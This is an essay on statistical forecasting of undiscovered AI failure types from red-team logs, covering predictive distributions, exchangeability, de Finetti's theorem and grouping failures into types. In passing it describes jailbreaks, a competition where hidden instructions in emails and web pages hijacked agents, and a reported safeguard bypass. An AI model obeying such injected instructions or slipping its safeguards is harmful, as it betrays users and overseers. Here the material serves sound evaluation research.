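# Forecasting undiscovered AI failures from a red-team sample: predictive distributions and exchangeability

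## What a red-team forecast has to predict

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an organised search for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Testers typically look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. They may write their inputs by hand, generate them in bulk with another AI model, or do both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key advantage of red teaming over fixed benchmarks is that testers can tailor their inputs to the specific system they are testing.

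A campaign is all the attempts made in one red-teaming exercise, and an attempt is one recorded trial of an attack or test input against a fixed version of the system. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list the choice of version among the main steps in designing a campaign, because findings about an early version can be obsolete once the developer updates the system. They also have testers document each finding, commonly with the prompt and response, a category and a level of risk, which provides the data for a forecast.

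"Failure" always means the system's failure. If the attack works, the attempt is a failure; if the system holds, it is a pass.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% overall and ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust.

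The competition found fewer than 8,648 different ways of failing, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. Two successful attacks that differed by a comma both stayed in. A failure type is a class of successful attacks that count as the same underlying failure under a stated rule, and the number of types depends heavily on the rule. If each pairing of a model with a scenario were one type, the competition could have found at most 533 types.

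### Why a finished campaign leaves a question

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours before the release had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. By June 12 the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the bypass as minor, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June. The bounty's result therefore still held, but it covered only one severe kind of failure. It didn't show how many narrower kinds remained undiscovered, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

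Deployment can reveal failures that testing missed partly because it involves far more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that handle billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test queries. Among a billion daily queries, it would occur about 10,000 times.

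The *International AI Safety Report* warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when testers had little access or few resources. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1970, when he wrote that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. A forecast claims less than a proof would, because it only assigns probabilities to what further testing would find. To make one, forecasters first have to specify which outcome they are predicting.

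### Four quantities that people confuse

The statistics come from ecology. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) poses the basic problem with a zoologist on an island who observes one animal at a time. Each observation is of species $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the zoologist knows neither these probabilities nor the number of species. In red teaming, attempts correspond to animals and failure types to species, except that most attempts belong to no species because the system usually passes. For simplicity, we also assume that each attempt reveals at most one failure type.

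The failure rate per attempt is then the sum of the $p_i$ over all types, including those the campaign has not found. The usual estimate is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks judged successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue for distinguishing this observed fraction from the underlying probability. That probability is defined only once someone specifies which attacks it covers and what counts as success. The judge who scores the responses, human or automated, applies that definition of success imperfectly.

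The discovery probability is the probability that the next attempt reveals a failure type not yet seen. It is the same sum, restricted to the unseen types:

$$U = \sum_{i\ \text{unseen}} p_i .$$

It can never exceed the failure rate, and it can be far smaller if most failures are repeats.

The number of new failure types in the next $m$ attempts is a count, and chance affects it even if all the $p_i$ are known. A type with probability $p_i$ stays hidden through $m$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p_i)^m$, so the expected count is

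$$\sum_{i\ \text{unseen}} \left[\,1-(1-p_i)^m\,\right].$$

The last quantity is the total number of types still unfound, which includes every type with a probability above zero, however small. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows that the expected count equals the discovery probability when $m = 1$ and approaches the total as $m$ grows without limit. Eriksson distinguishes how much one *could* discover from how much one *will*, and remarks that people sometimes confuse the two.

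Two invented systems, each after 1,000 attempts, show how far apart the quantities can lie:

| System | Failure rate | Discovery probability | Expected new types in next 1,000 attempts | Types still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 types, each with probability 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | about 0.2% | about 2 | about 198 |
| B: 3 types, each with probability 1 in 10 | 30% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

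System A hardly ever fails, but nearly all its failure types remain undiscovered. The campaign has found every failure type in System B, which fails three times in ten. A developer who repaired every known failure would eliminate all of B's failures but only about 1% of A's failure types.

This does not make A the worse system to release. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that a release decision should depend on the probability that a user encounters an unknown defect, not on how many defects remain. Ten defects behind an obscure configuration menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. Someone planning a second round of testing, or hiring people to repair what it finds, needs a forecast of the number of new defects found in the next $m$ attempts. The total number of defects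 matters mostly to someone who wants to claim that the search is complete. This is a common aim, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as seeing a system's entire "harm surface".

Estimates of the total can also be very unstable. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software large numbers of generated inputs, on a library for reading images. The types were execution paths, distinct routes through the code, rather than failures. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had caused no crashes, and the estimated discovery probability was 7 in a million. Yet the fuzzer had covered only an estimated 77.6% of the paths it could reach, which put the total near 6,400 and left about 1,400 unfound. Twelve hours later the same method put the total at roughly 5,200, but by the end of a week the fuzzer had found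 5,392 paths. The later estimate was therefore too low, and the earlier one was probably too high by about a thousand.

### From a prior to a forecast

The $p_i$ are unknown, so a forecaster has to reason about them with probabilities too. Bayesian statistics does this in three steps. Write $\theta$ for whatever is unknown about the system, which might be a single failure rate or the whole list of $p_i$. The prior is a probability distribution for $\theta$ before the campaign. The parameter posterior is the distribution for $\theta$ after it, which Bayes' rule obtains by giving more weight to the values that made the observed results probable. The posterior predictive distribution is the probability distribution of future observations given those already made. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give its formula. With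 $D$ for the results so far and $y$ for the next observation, it amounts to

$$p(y\mid D) = \int p(y\mid \theta, D)\,\pi(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Here $\pi(\theta\mid D)$ is the posterior density of $\theta$. The formula averages the predictions under each possible value of $\theta$, weighting each by the posterior probability of that value. Replacing $y$ with the whole block of $m$ results gives a forecast for the next $m$ attempts.

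Suppose ten attempts have produced two failures, and the forecaster began by treating every failure rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The parameter posterior then has a density proportional to $\theta^2(1-\theta)^8$, with a mean of 0.25, so the predictive probability that the next attempt fails is 25%. A forecaster who used only the mean would calculate the probability that the next ten attempts all pass as $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. The predictive distribution averages over the whole posterior and gives 12.4%. This is higher because, after only ten attempts, the true failure rate might well be 10% or lower, which would make ten passes in a row much more probable.

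Both distributions rest on the same prior, model and campaign, so neither contains evidence that the other lacks. Only the predictive distribution can be checked directly, because nobody observes a failure rate. If the forecaster's posterior is concentrated near 25% and a colleague's near 15%, no single event will show which is right. But each posterior also implies a distribution for the number of failures in the next 100 attempts, and once those attempts are run, anyone can score the two forecasts by the probability each gave to the result. Fortini and Petrone trace this emphasis on prediction to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probability ultimately attaches to observable events and that parameters are an intermediate step in predicting them.

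The four quantities differ in how well they meet this standard. Testers can count the new failure types in the next $m$ attempts, given an agreed rule for types. The discovery probability also meets it in its predictive form, the posterior average of $U$, because the next attempt either reveals a new type or does not. The failure rate has to be turned into a forecast of failures before anyone can check it. Further testing can refute a low figure for the total number of unfound types by finding more types than it allows, but no finite amount of testing can confirm any figure, because a sufficiently rare type could still be hidden.

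### Exchangeability

To compute any of these forecasts, the forecaster needs a probability for whole sequences of results. The usual starting point is to judge the sequence exchangeable, meaning that it is equally probable in every order. For example, if exactly one of three attempts fails, the possible records are FPP, PFP and PPF, where F is a failure and P is a pass. Under exchangeability, all three have the same probability, regardless of when the failure occurred. The same definition applies to records that name the failure types, such as "pass, type 1, pass, type 2".

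This is easy to confuse with independence, under which the result of one attempt tells the forecaster nothing about the next. Return to the forecaster who starts with all failure rates equally probable. The first attempt has probability 1/2 of failing. If it does fail, high failure rates become more credible, and the probability that the second fails rises to 2/3; if it passes, that probability drops to 1/3. The results are plainly not independent. Now multiply along each record:

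- FPP: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12
- PFP: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12
- PPF: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The sequence is still exchangeable. Independent attempts with one constant failure rate are also exchangeable, so independence of that sort is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and it is far too strong for forecasting. Fortini and Petrone point out that a forecaster who assumed it outright would give the next observation the same probability whatever the earlier data, even after a thousand failures in a row.

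Attempts can be dependent in an observer's probabilities even when no attempt physically affects another. Fortini and Petrone use the example of drawing balls from an urn whose mix of colours is fixed but unknown, returning each ball before the next draw. No draw influences the next, but each gives the observer information about the mix, and therefore about later draws. If the observer knew the mix, the draws would be independent. Exchangeability in this sense describes the observer's information rather than the mechanism in the urn.

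The judgement of exchangeability is hard to fault for draws from an urn but easier to question for a red-team log. A tester who finds a weak spot on the fortieth attempt may spend the next twenty on variations of it, and the failures then cluster late in the record because later attempts depended on earlier results. De Finetti's representation theorem leads from exchangeability to the combination of model and prior that the integral above requires, but it does not determine which prior to use. This leaves open whether a judgement of exchangeability justifies the forecast and whether red-team attempts warrant that judgement.

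## What de Finetti's theorem does and does not justify

To judge a campaign's attempts exchangeable is only to hold that their order makes no difference to their probability. De Finetti's representation theorem derives both a model and a prior from that judgement. Suppose that each attempt either fails or passes, and that the forecaster would still judge the sequence exchangeable if it ran forever. Two things then follow, in the version that Fortini and Petrone state. With probability one, the fraction of failed attempts settles towards some limit $\theta$. There is also exactly one probability distribution $\pi$ for that limit, and any particular record of $n$ attempts with $k$ failures has probability

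$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the record if attempts are independent and each fails with probability $\theta$. The sequence therefore behaves as if someone had drawn a failure rate from $\pi$ once and then run independent attempts at that rate. With a uniform $\pi$, the integral for one failure in three attempts is 1/12, the figure calculated above for each of FPP, PFP and PPF. If attempts have more than two possible outcomes, such as "pass", "type 1" and "type 2", a list of probabilities replaces the single rate.

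The words "as if" are needed because nobody actually draws the system's failure rate. The rate is fixed but unknown, like the urn's mix of colours. The distribution $\pi$ describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate and serves as the prior.

Statisticians used integrals of this kind long before de Finetti. According to Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, de Finetti contributed a philosophical justification for them that doesn't rely on objective chances or probabilities of probabilities. A forecaster no longer has to begin by assuming that the system has a constant unknown failure rate. The forecaster can instead begin with a judgement about observable records, and the familiar calculation with a prior and a posterior follows.

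### The same condition, stated for predictions

A forecaster can also skip the prior and write a rule for predicting the next attempt's result from the results so far. Such a rule always defines probabilities for whole sequences, but the sequences need not be exchangeable. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that together are equivalent to exchangeability. The prediction must not depend on the order of past results, and, given any past record, the next two results must be equally probable in either order.

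For passes and failures, let $p(n,k)$ be the predicted probability of failure after $k$ failures in $n$ attempts. Writing the rule this way already meets the condition on past results, since it uses only the counts. The condition on the next two results then becomes

$$p(n,k)\,[1-p(n+1,k+1)] = [1-p(n,k)]\;p(n+1,k).$$

Suppose a tester predicts a 10% chance of failure on each attempt until something fails, and 50% on each attempt after that. This rule uses only the counts of passes and failures, but before testing starts it gives "fail, pass" a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% and "pass, fail" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. No prior on a constant failure rate could produce these predictions, because any such prior gives both orders the same probability. The rule also implies, before the first attempt, a 14% chance that the second attempt fails, compared with 10% for the first, so the tester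 is implicitly predicting a change in the failure rate.

### Campaigns that cannot go on forever

The theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a finite one. If exactly three of 100 prompts break the system and a tester runs each prompt once in random order, every order is equally probable, so the results are exchangeable. The first prompt has a 3% chance of causing a failure. If it does, two bad prompts remain among 99, and the chance for the second attempt falls to about 2%. Independent attempts with an unknown failure rate can't produce this drop, because a failure then makes high rates more credible and can never lower the probability of another. Zabell (1989) raises the same objection to applying the classical analysis when an observer notes the colours of ravens and tags each bird.

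*Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977) shows that a short exchangeable sequence is almost a mixture of independent experiments if it can be extended to a much longer exchangeable one. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the longer length. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds this error. For $k$ attempts from an exchangeable sequence of length $N$, with $c$ possible outcomes per attempt, some mixture of independent, identically distributed attempts gives every event a probability within $2ck/N$ of the correct one. If the number of possible outcomes is infinite, the bound is $k(k-1)/N$.

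Suppose testers draw 2,000 prompts at random, without repeats, from a library of a million. If each result is simply pass or fail, $c = 2$ and the error is at most 4 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to ignore in most forecasts. If each failure also has a type and there is no limit on the number of types, the bound is about 4, which is useless because no probability can be wrong by more than 1. The library would need about 500 million prompts to bring it down to 0.8 points. These are worst cases, but Diaconis and Freedman give examples showing that neither bound can be replaced by one that shrinks faster. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews later versions and proves tight bounds for outcomes of any kind.

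The finite form of the theorem is less of a concern for testers who write new attacks, because they have no fixed library to exhaust. Choosing a prior is a problem both for them and for testers who draw from a fixed library.

### A thousand attempts without a failure

Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, watch the same campaign of 1,000 attempts, all of which pass. Both judge the attempts exchangeable and update by Bayes' rule.

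Ana starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate. After $n$ passes the posterior density is $(n+1)(1-\theta)^n$, so the probability that the next $m$ attempts also pass is

$$(n+1)\int_0^1(1-\theta)^{n+m}\,d\theta=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

The probability of no failures in another 1,000 attempts is 1,001/2,001, or about 0.50. For another million it is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.001, so Ana is nearly certain that at least one will fail.

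Ben puts half the prior on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. Before the campaign, Ben's probability of $n$ straight passes was $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}$. Dividing the same expression for $n+m$ passes by the one for $n$ gives Ben's forecast:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{n+m+2}{n+m+1}.$$

Ben's probability of seeing no failures is 0.9995 for the next 1,000 attempts and 0.999 for the next million. The 1,000 passes already observed were certain if the failure rate is zero, but had a probability of only 1/1,001 under the uniform half of his prior. Observing them therefore raised his probability that the rate is zero from 50% to 99.9%.

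Less extreme changes to the prior also have large effects. In the table, each prior spreads its remaining weight uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Prior on the failure rate | Chance that the next attempt fails | Next 1,000 all pass | Next 1,000,000 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Ana) | 1 in 1,002 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Half on exactly zero (Ben) | 1 in 1,004,004 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| 1% on exactly zero | about 1 in 11,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
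| Half on one in a million | about 1 in 500,000 | 0.9985 | 0.37 |

After a thousand clean attempts, a forecaster who initially gave only a 1% probability to the system never failing is 91% confident that the next million attempts will also be clean. Ben's forecast for those million attempts falls from 0.999 to 0.37 if the half of his prior placed on a failure rate of zero is moved to a rate of one in a million. The campaign provides almost no evidence for choosing between these two rates, because a thousand clean attempts have a probability of 1 under the first and 0.999 under the second.

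A single failure would end the disagreement between Ana and Ben. It would rule out a zero rate, and because the rest of Ben's prior is uniform, their forecasts would be identical from then on. Until then, both are using the theorem correctly. The theorem guarantees that each of them has a prior, but as Zabell notes, that prior can in principle be anything.

For a single further attempt, Ana's prior gives Laplace's rule of succession, and Ben's gives a rule that J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain that Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that every future case will follow a pattern, however many past cases have followed it. They consider predictions from Haldane's rule and its variants closer to common sense.

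Haldane's view may be sensible for a law of nature, but the case for it is weaker for an AI model. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, even the most robust of the 13 models failed in 0.5% of attempts. Anyone who gives a similar model an even chance of never failing would have to explain why it is so different from those 13. A zero rate is easier to defend for a failure that the design seems to rule out, such as sending an email from a system with no network connection. De Finetti's theorem does not supply these arguments, which depend on knowledge of the system.

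### Whether exchangeability answers Hume

Inferring the results of future attempts from past ones raises the problem of induction. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Hume's argument. Such inferences seem to assume that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove this by pure reasoning, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Any argument from experience would be circular, because it would already rely on that assumption.

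Exchangeability seems to justify expecting later trials to resemble earlier ones without a proof that nature is uniform. Lomas gives the argument in a review of Zabell's *Symmetry and Its Discontents*. If you regard every pattern with the same number of successes as equally probable, and an event occurs with a certain frequency in the early trials, consistency requires you to expect a similar frequency later. On this account, the expectation follows from your judgement of symmetry and the rules of probability.

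One of the two gaps in the argument is the judgment of exchangeability itself. Judging attempts exchangeable means treating attempt 1,001 as interchangeable with attempt 7 before anyone has run it, which is very close to assuming what Hume said we could not establish. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. If the developer replaces the model after attempt 1,000 without announcing it, the log of the first 1,000 attempts will be the same as if the model had not changed, but the forecast will be about the old model.

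De Finetti's theorem also does not determine the prior. A forecaster who is certain that the failure rate is 10% can judge the attempts exchangeable but, like anyone who assumes independence outright, will stay at 10% whatever happens. Exchangeability leads a forecaster to expect past frequencies to continue only if the prior does not rule out those frequencies.

Philosophers once hoped to fill this gap with the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to alternatives they have no reason to tell apart. Henderson reports the standard objection that the answer depends on how one divides up the alternatives. A forecaster who is indifferent about the failure rate per attempt gives a 10% probability to rates below 10%. If the testers work in sessions of ten attempts, and the forecaster is instead indifferent about the chance that a session contains a failure, per-attempt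 rates below 10% have a probability of 65%, even though the system is the same.

Most writers have since given up looking for a prior that reason alone determines. De Finetti and other subjectivists never wanted one. Henderson explains that, on their view, a prior may express personal opinion or background knowledge, and no prior is unreasonable before experience. This view therefore allows Ana's and Ben's priors, but it also allows Carl's, which is an awkward result.

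Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction*, examines a range of attempts to justify induction by probability, including de Finetti's, and finds that they fail. Millican sees some hope in an argument based on the physicist Edwin Jaynes's work on geometrical probability, but on the whole thinks Hume is vindicated. The philosopher Colin Howson takes a more moderate position, which Henderson calls a "logical solution". Howson holds that inductive reasoning can be sound in the way that deductive reasoning is, provided it starts from suitable premises, at least one of which must be empirical.

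Howson's position seems the right one for red teaming. Skyrms argues in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism* (2014) that inductive scepticism comes in grades, and that there is little to say to someone who doubts everything. A developer reading a forecast is rarely that sceptical, but wants to know why attempts by next month's testers should resemble this month's, and why the forecaster thought a zero failure rate plausible. De Finetti's theorem shows that these are the right questions, since the forecast follows from the answers. Those answers depend on how the testers ran the campaign and on what people know about similar systems.

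### Coherence and calibration

Ana, Ben and Carl are all coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability and they revise them by conditioning on what they observe. Calibration is a separate property. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Coherence only concerns how a forecaster's own probabilities fit together, so we can check it without running any attempts, whereas checking calibration requires comparing the probabilities with what happens.

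One campaign can't show whether Ana or Ben is calibrated, but many could. Suppose that 1,000 different systems each pass 1,000 attempts, and that testers then run 1,000 more on each. If Ana and Ben each apply their own prior to every system, Ana should expect about 500 systems to fail at least once in the second round, and Ben should expect about 0.5. If 60 systems fail, both were badly calibrated, even though their forecasts were coherent. The result would also help testers choose a prior for the next system, as long as that system resembled the others.

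Fortini and Petrone discuss a result that does not remove the need for such checks, because it assumes exchangeability. For an exchangeable sequence, the predictions and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit with probability one. De Finetti used this result for passes and failures to explain why, after many attempts, it is acceptable to use the observed fraction of failures as the predicted probability that the next attempt fails.

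But "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own probabilities. Carl predicts 10% from the start and is certain that the fraction of failures will approach 10%, so under Carl's probabilities the prediction and the fraction are certain to converge. If the system actually fails half the time, they will never converge, because Carl gave that possibility a probability of zero. Fortini and Petrone mention this kind of forecast as the extreme case of a rule that converges immediately without any learning from the data.

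Even an open-minded forecaster has only a long-run guarantee. It doesn't specify how many attempts are enough, and the table above shows that 1,000 can be far too few for reasonable people's forecasts to agree. It also doesn't apply if the sequence isn't actually exchangeable, for instance because the testers get better at finding failures.

### Reporting predictions instead of parameters

Because the prior causes so much trouble, a forecaster may want to leave it out and report only predictions. De Finetti's view of parameters as only an intermediate step supports this. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) lists four merits of choosing the predictions directly. The forecaster doesn't have to pick a prior explicitly, and doesn't have to assume any particular distribution for the data. The probabilities concern only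 observable facts. The forecaster can also build the rule one step at a time, deciding how to predict the next result after seeing the previous ones.

The argument about observable facts is the strongest for red teaming. Anyone can score a prediction about observable results afterwards, and the prediction can also expose a bad prior before the campaign begins. Zabell recounts that Thomas Bayes reached the uniform prior by assuming that every number of successes, from none to all the trials, was equally probable. That assumption about observable counts fixes the prior completely. So Ana's uniform prior, which looks like an expression of ignorance, implies that 1,000 failures in 1,000 attempts are as probable as none. It also implies a 90% chance of more than 100 failures. Few people would accept those predictions for a model already trained to refuse, and they can reject them without an opinion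 about $\theta$.

However, a forecaster who specifies only a prediction rule still commits to a prior. Berti and colleagues note that, for exchangeable data, choosing a prior and choosing a prediction rule are equivalent ways of fixing the same probabilities, and the rule uniquely determines the prior. Camerlenghi and Favaro (2021), in *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models*, describe the same one-to-one correspondence for models of species. Someone who always predicts failure with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ has adopted Ana's uniform prior, perhaps without knowing it. Berti and colleagues also concede that choosing a good rule directly may be as hard as choosing a prior.

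Fortini and Petrone describe how to go in the other direction and recover the parameter posterior from predictions alone. The procedure starts with the campaign's results and uses the prediction rule to simulate the next attempt. The simulated result is added to the record before the next prediction, and this continues for a very large number of attempts. Repeating the whole simulation many times and recording the final fraction of failures each time gives a sample from the posterior distribution of the failure rate. The posterior can therefore be read as a forecast of the fraction of failures in a campaign that never ends.

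A prediction for a single attempt can also leave out information that a posterior would include. Before any attempts, Ana and Dora both give the first one a 50% chance of failing, but only Dora is certain that the failure rate is exactly one half. Ana gives ten straight passes a probability of 1/11, about 9%, while Dora gives them 1/1,024, about 0.1%. A predictive report should therefore cover blocks of attempts of several lengths. It should also state the prior, or the rule that implies it, so that readers can tell whether a reassuring number came from the campaign or from an assumption like Ben's.

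Predicting directly does let a forecaster weaken exchangeability. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021) say in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* that it is quite hard in practice to check whether a prediction rule makes the data exchangeable. They propose the weaker condition that, given the record so far, every future observation has the same predictive distribution. A rule can satisfy this condition and still give recent results more weight than old ones, which exchangeability forbids but a red-team forecaster might want. The condition still makes the hundredth attempt from now as likely to find a failure as the next one, so it would not suit a campaign whose testers are expected to improve.

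### Failure types that nobody listed in advance

The classical theorem has another limitation when the forecast concerns new failure types. It describes a sequence of outcomes, and forecasters who apply it usually list the possible outcomes beforehand. They can do this when the outcomes are "pass" and "fail", but nobody has a complete list of failure types, and the forecast is about the types that any current list omits.

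Zabell compares this to exploring new terrain. A visitor may expect to see crows and then come across a giant panda. The visitor had no prior opinion about pandas, not even that they were impossible. Bayesian updating seems unable to handle this, because it revises old probabilities and here there are none to revise. Yet the surprise is informative. If a region turns out to be rich in species, the chance of meeting any particular one again is probably small.

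Zabell's solution, drawn from the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, is to record only which observations belong together, without naming the species in advance. In a red-team log, that might mean recording that attempts 12 and 40 failed in the same way and that attempt 31 failed in a different way. Such a grouping is called a partition. The forecaster judges partitions exchangeable if any two with the same group sizes are equally probable. Kingman proved a representation theorem for partitions that corresponds to de Finetti's, and it leads to prediction rules that reserve some probability for types not yet seen. The theorem does not determine the prior, and it takes the groups as given, so someone must first decide which failures in the log count as the same.

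## Turning a campaign log into counts of failure types

A campaign produces transcripts, and someone has to sort them into groups of matching failures before any theorem about partitions applies. To do this, they must decide what one attempt is, which system is under test, which attempts failed, and which failures are the same. Each decision changes the counts, and a forecaster who receives only the counts can't undo those decisions.

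### Attempts and versions

An attempt could be one message, one conversation, one agent run or one hour of a tester's work. The choice can greatly change the failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses to each harmful request and was scored on the most promising one, while the second had only one response. A request that works on 1% of single responses has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the same system can have a failure rate of 1% per response and 98% per batch.

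A forecaster also needs a unit that testers can repeat under the same conditions. Each message in a conversation builds on the previous ones, so it makes little sense to judge messages exchangeable. Conversations or agent runs that each start afresh are better units.

Measuring testing effort in hours is useful for budgeting, but hours are hard to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty to which Anthropic invited 405 people. The researchers estimated the hours worked from usage logs and calibrated the result against participants' own reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Because the upper figure is more than twice the lower one, a forecast for "the same amount of testing again" would be hard to check.

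Logging the smallest available unit is safest. Testers can combine individual responses into conversations later, but they can't recover either from a record of hours alone. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with the unit are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs.

The version under test includes the model and its settings, such as its standing instructions and its temperature, which controls how random its responses are. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses from two older Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Two settings can therefore have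 the same failure rate but different numbers of rare failures, which forecasts of new types mostly concern.

### The running example

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts against one version of an AI agent that handles email. Each attempt is a complete run from a fresh start. The agent fails in 100 of them, and the testers sort these failures into 30 types, giving each failed attempt exactly one type.

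| Times seen | Number of types | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6, 8, 10, 13 and 20 | 5 (one each) | 57 |
| Total | 30 | 100 |

Fourteen failure types, nearly half of the total, appeared only once (f1 = 14), and six appeared twice (f2 = 6). Five common types account for more than half of the failures. The types that appeared once, called singletons, matter most to the forecast. The simplest estimate of the discovery probability is the number of singletons divided by the number of attempts, which here is 1.4%.

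### When two failures are the same

The next table sorts the same 100 failures under five different rules.

| Rule | Types | Singletons | Types seen twice | Singletons / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failed attempt is its own type | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Finer: splits four of the types seen twice | 34 | 22 | 2 | 2.2% |
| The rule used in the log | 30 | 14 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Coarser: moves six singletons into the five commonest types | 24 | 8 | 6 | 0.8% |
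| Five broad categories of harm, each seen at least three times | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All five estimates can be reasonable, because they concern different events. The 10% is the estimated chance that the next attempt fails at all, since that rule counts every failure as new. The 0% is the estimated chance of finding a sixth category of harm. A reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell which event a forecast is about.

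Changing the counting rule can even produce contradictory estimates. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to list theorems or diseases. They removed invalid answers, merged different names for the same item, and estimated how many items each model could list in total. For one model, Mistral 7B, they counted 489 anatomical diseases and estimated a total of 1,723. When they accepted any human disease, the count rose to 859 but the estimated total fell to 1,276. Every anatomical disease is a human disease, so at least one of the estimated totals must be wrong.

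Automatic rules for grouping software crashes can also split them far too finely. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes repeated runs of two fuzzers on cxxfilt, a utility that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. One common rule, which separates crashes whose inputs exercised different parts of the code, gave 57,044 "unique" crashes. Another, which compares the three most recent function calls before the crash, gave 595. To count the actual bugs, the researchers ran every crashing input on 812 versions of the program and grouped the inputs by the code change that stopped the crash. Apart from a few inputs that they couldn't assign, all the crashes came from nine bugs.

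Defining a failure type by its repair is attractive for AI systems too, because the forecast is then about work the developer will have to do. Applying this definition still takes judgement, and the researchers had to split one batch of code changes by hand into five repairs. The definition is harder to apply when a developer repairs a model by retraining it, because one round might stop several unrelated failures, or only some examples of one failure.

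Rules can also merge distinct failures. In the cxxfilt study, about 16% of the call patterns matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug had caused only two crashes, both with call patterns that other bugs also produced, so the rule could have hidden it completely. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of error in firmware, the software built into devices. In one case, a difference in timing added a function to the call record and made one bug look like two. In the other, two bugs corrupted the same piece of memory and crashed the program at the same place, so a rule based on crash location would count them as one.

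An email agent could send out the same confidential file because of either of two weaknesses. Testers who sort failures only by outcome would record one type, and the second weakness might remain after the first is fixed. Merging a singleton into a common type also lowers the estimated discovery probability, so the campaign seems more complete than it is.

### False singletons

Some singletons in a log don't correspond to any separate failure. One cause is a mistake by the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected recorded rate is

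$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of passes that it wrongly marks as failures. When real failures are rare, even a small FPR matters, because it applies to nearly all the attempts.

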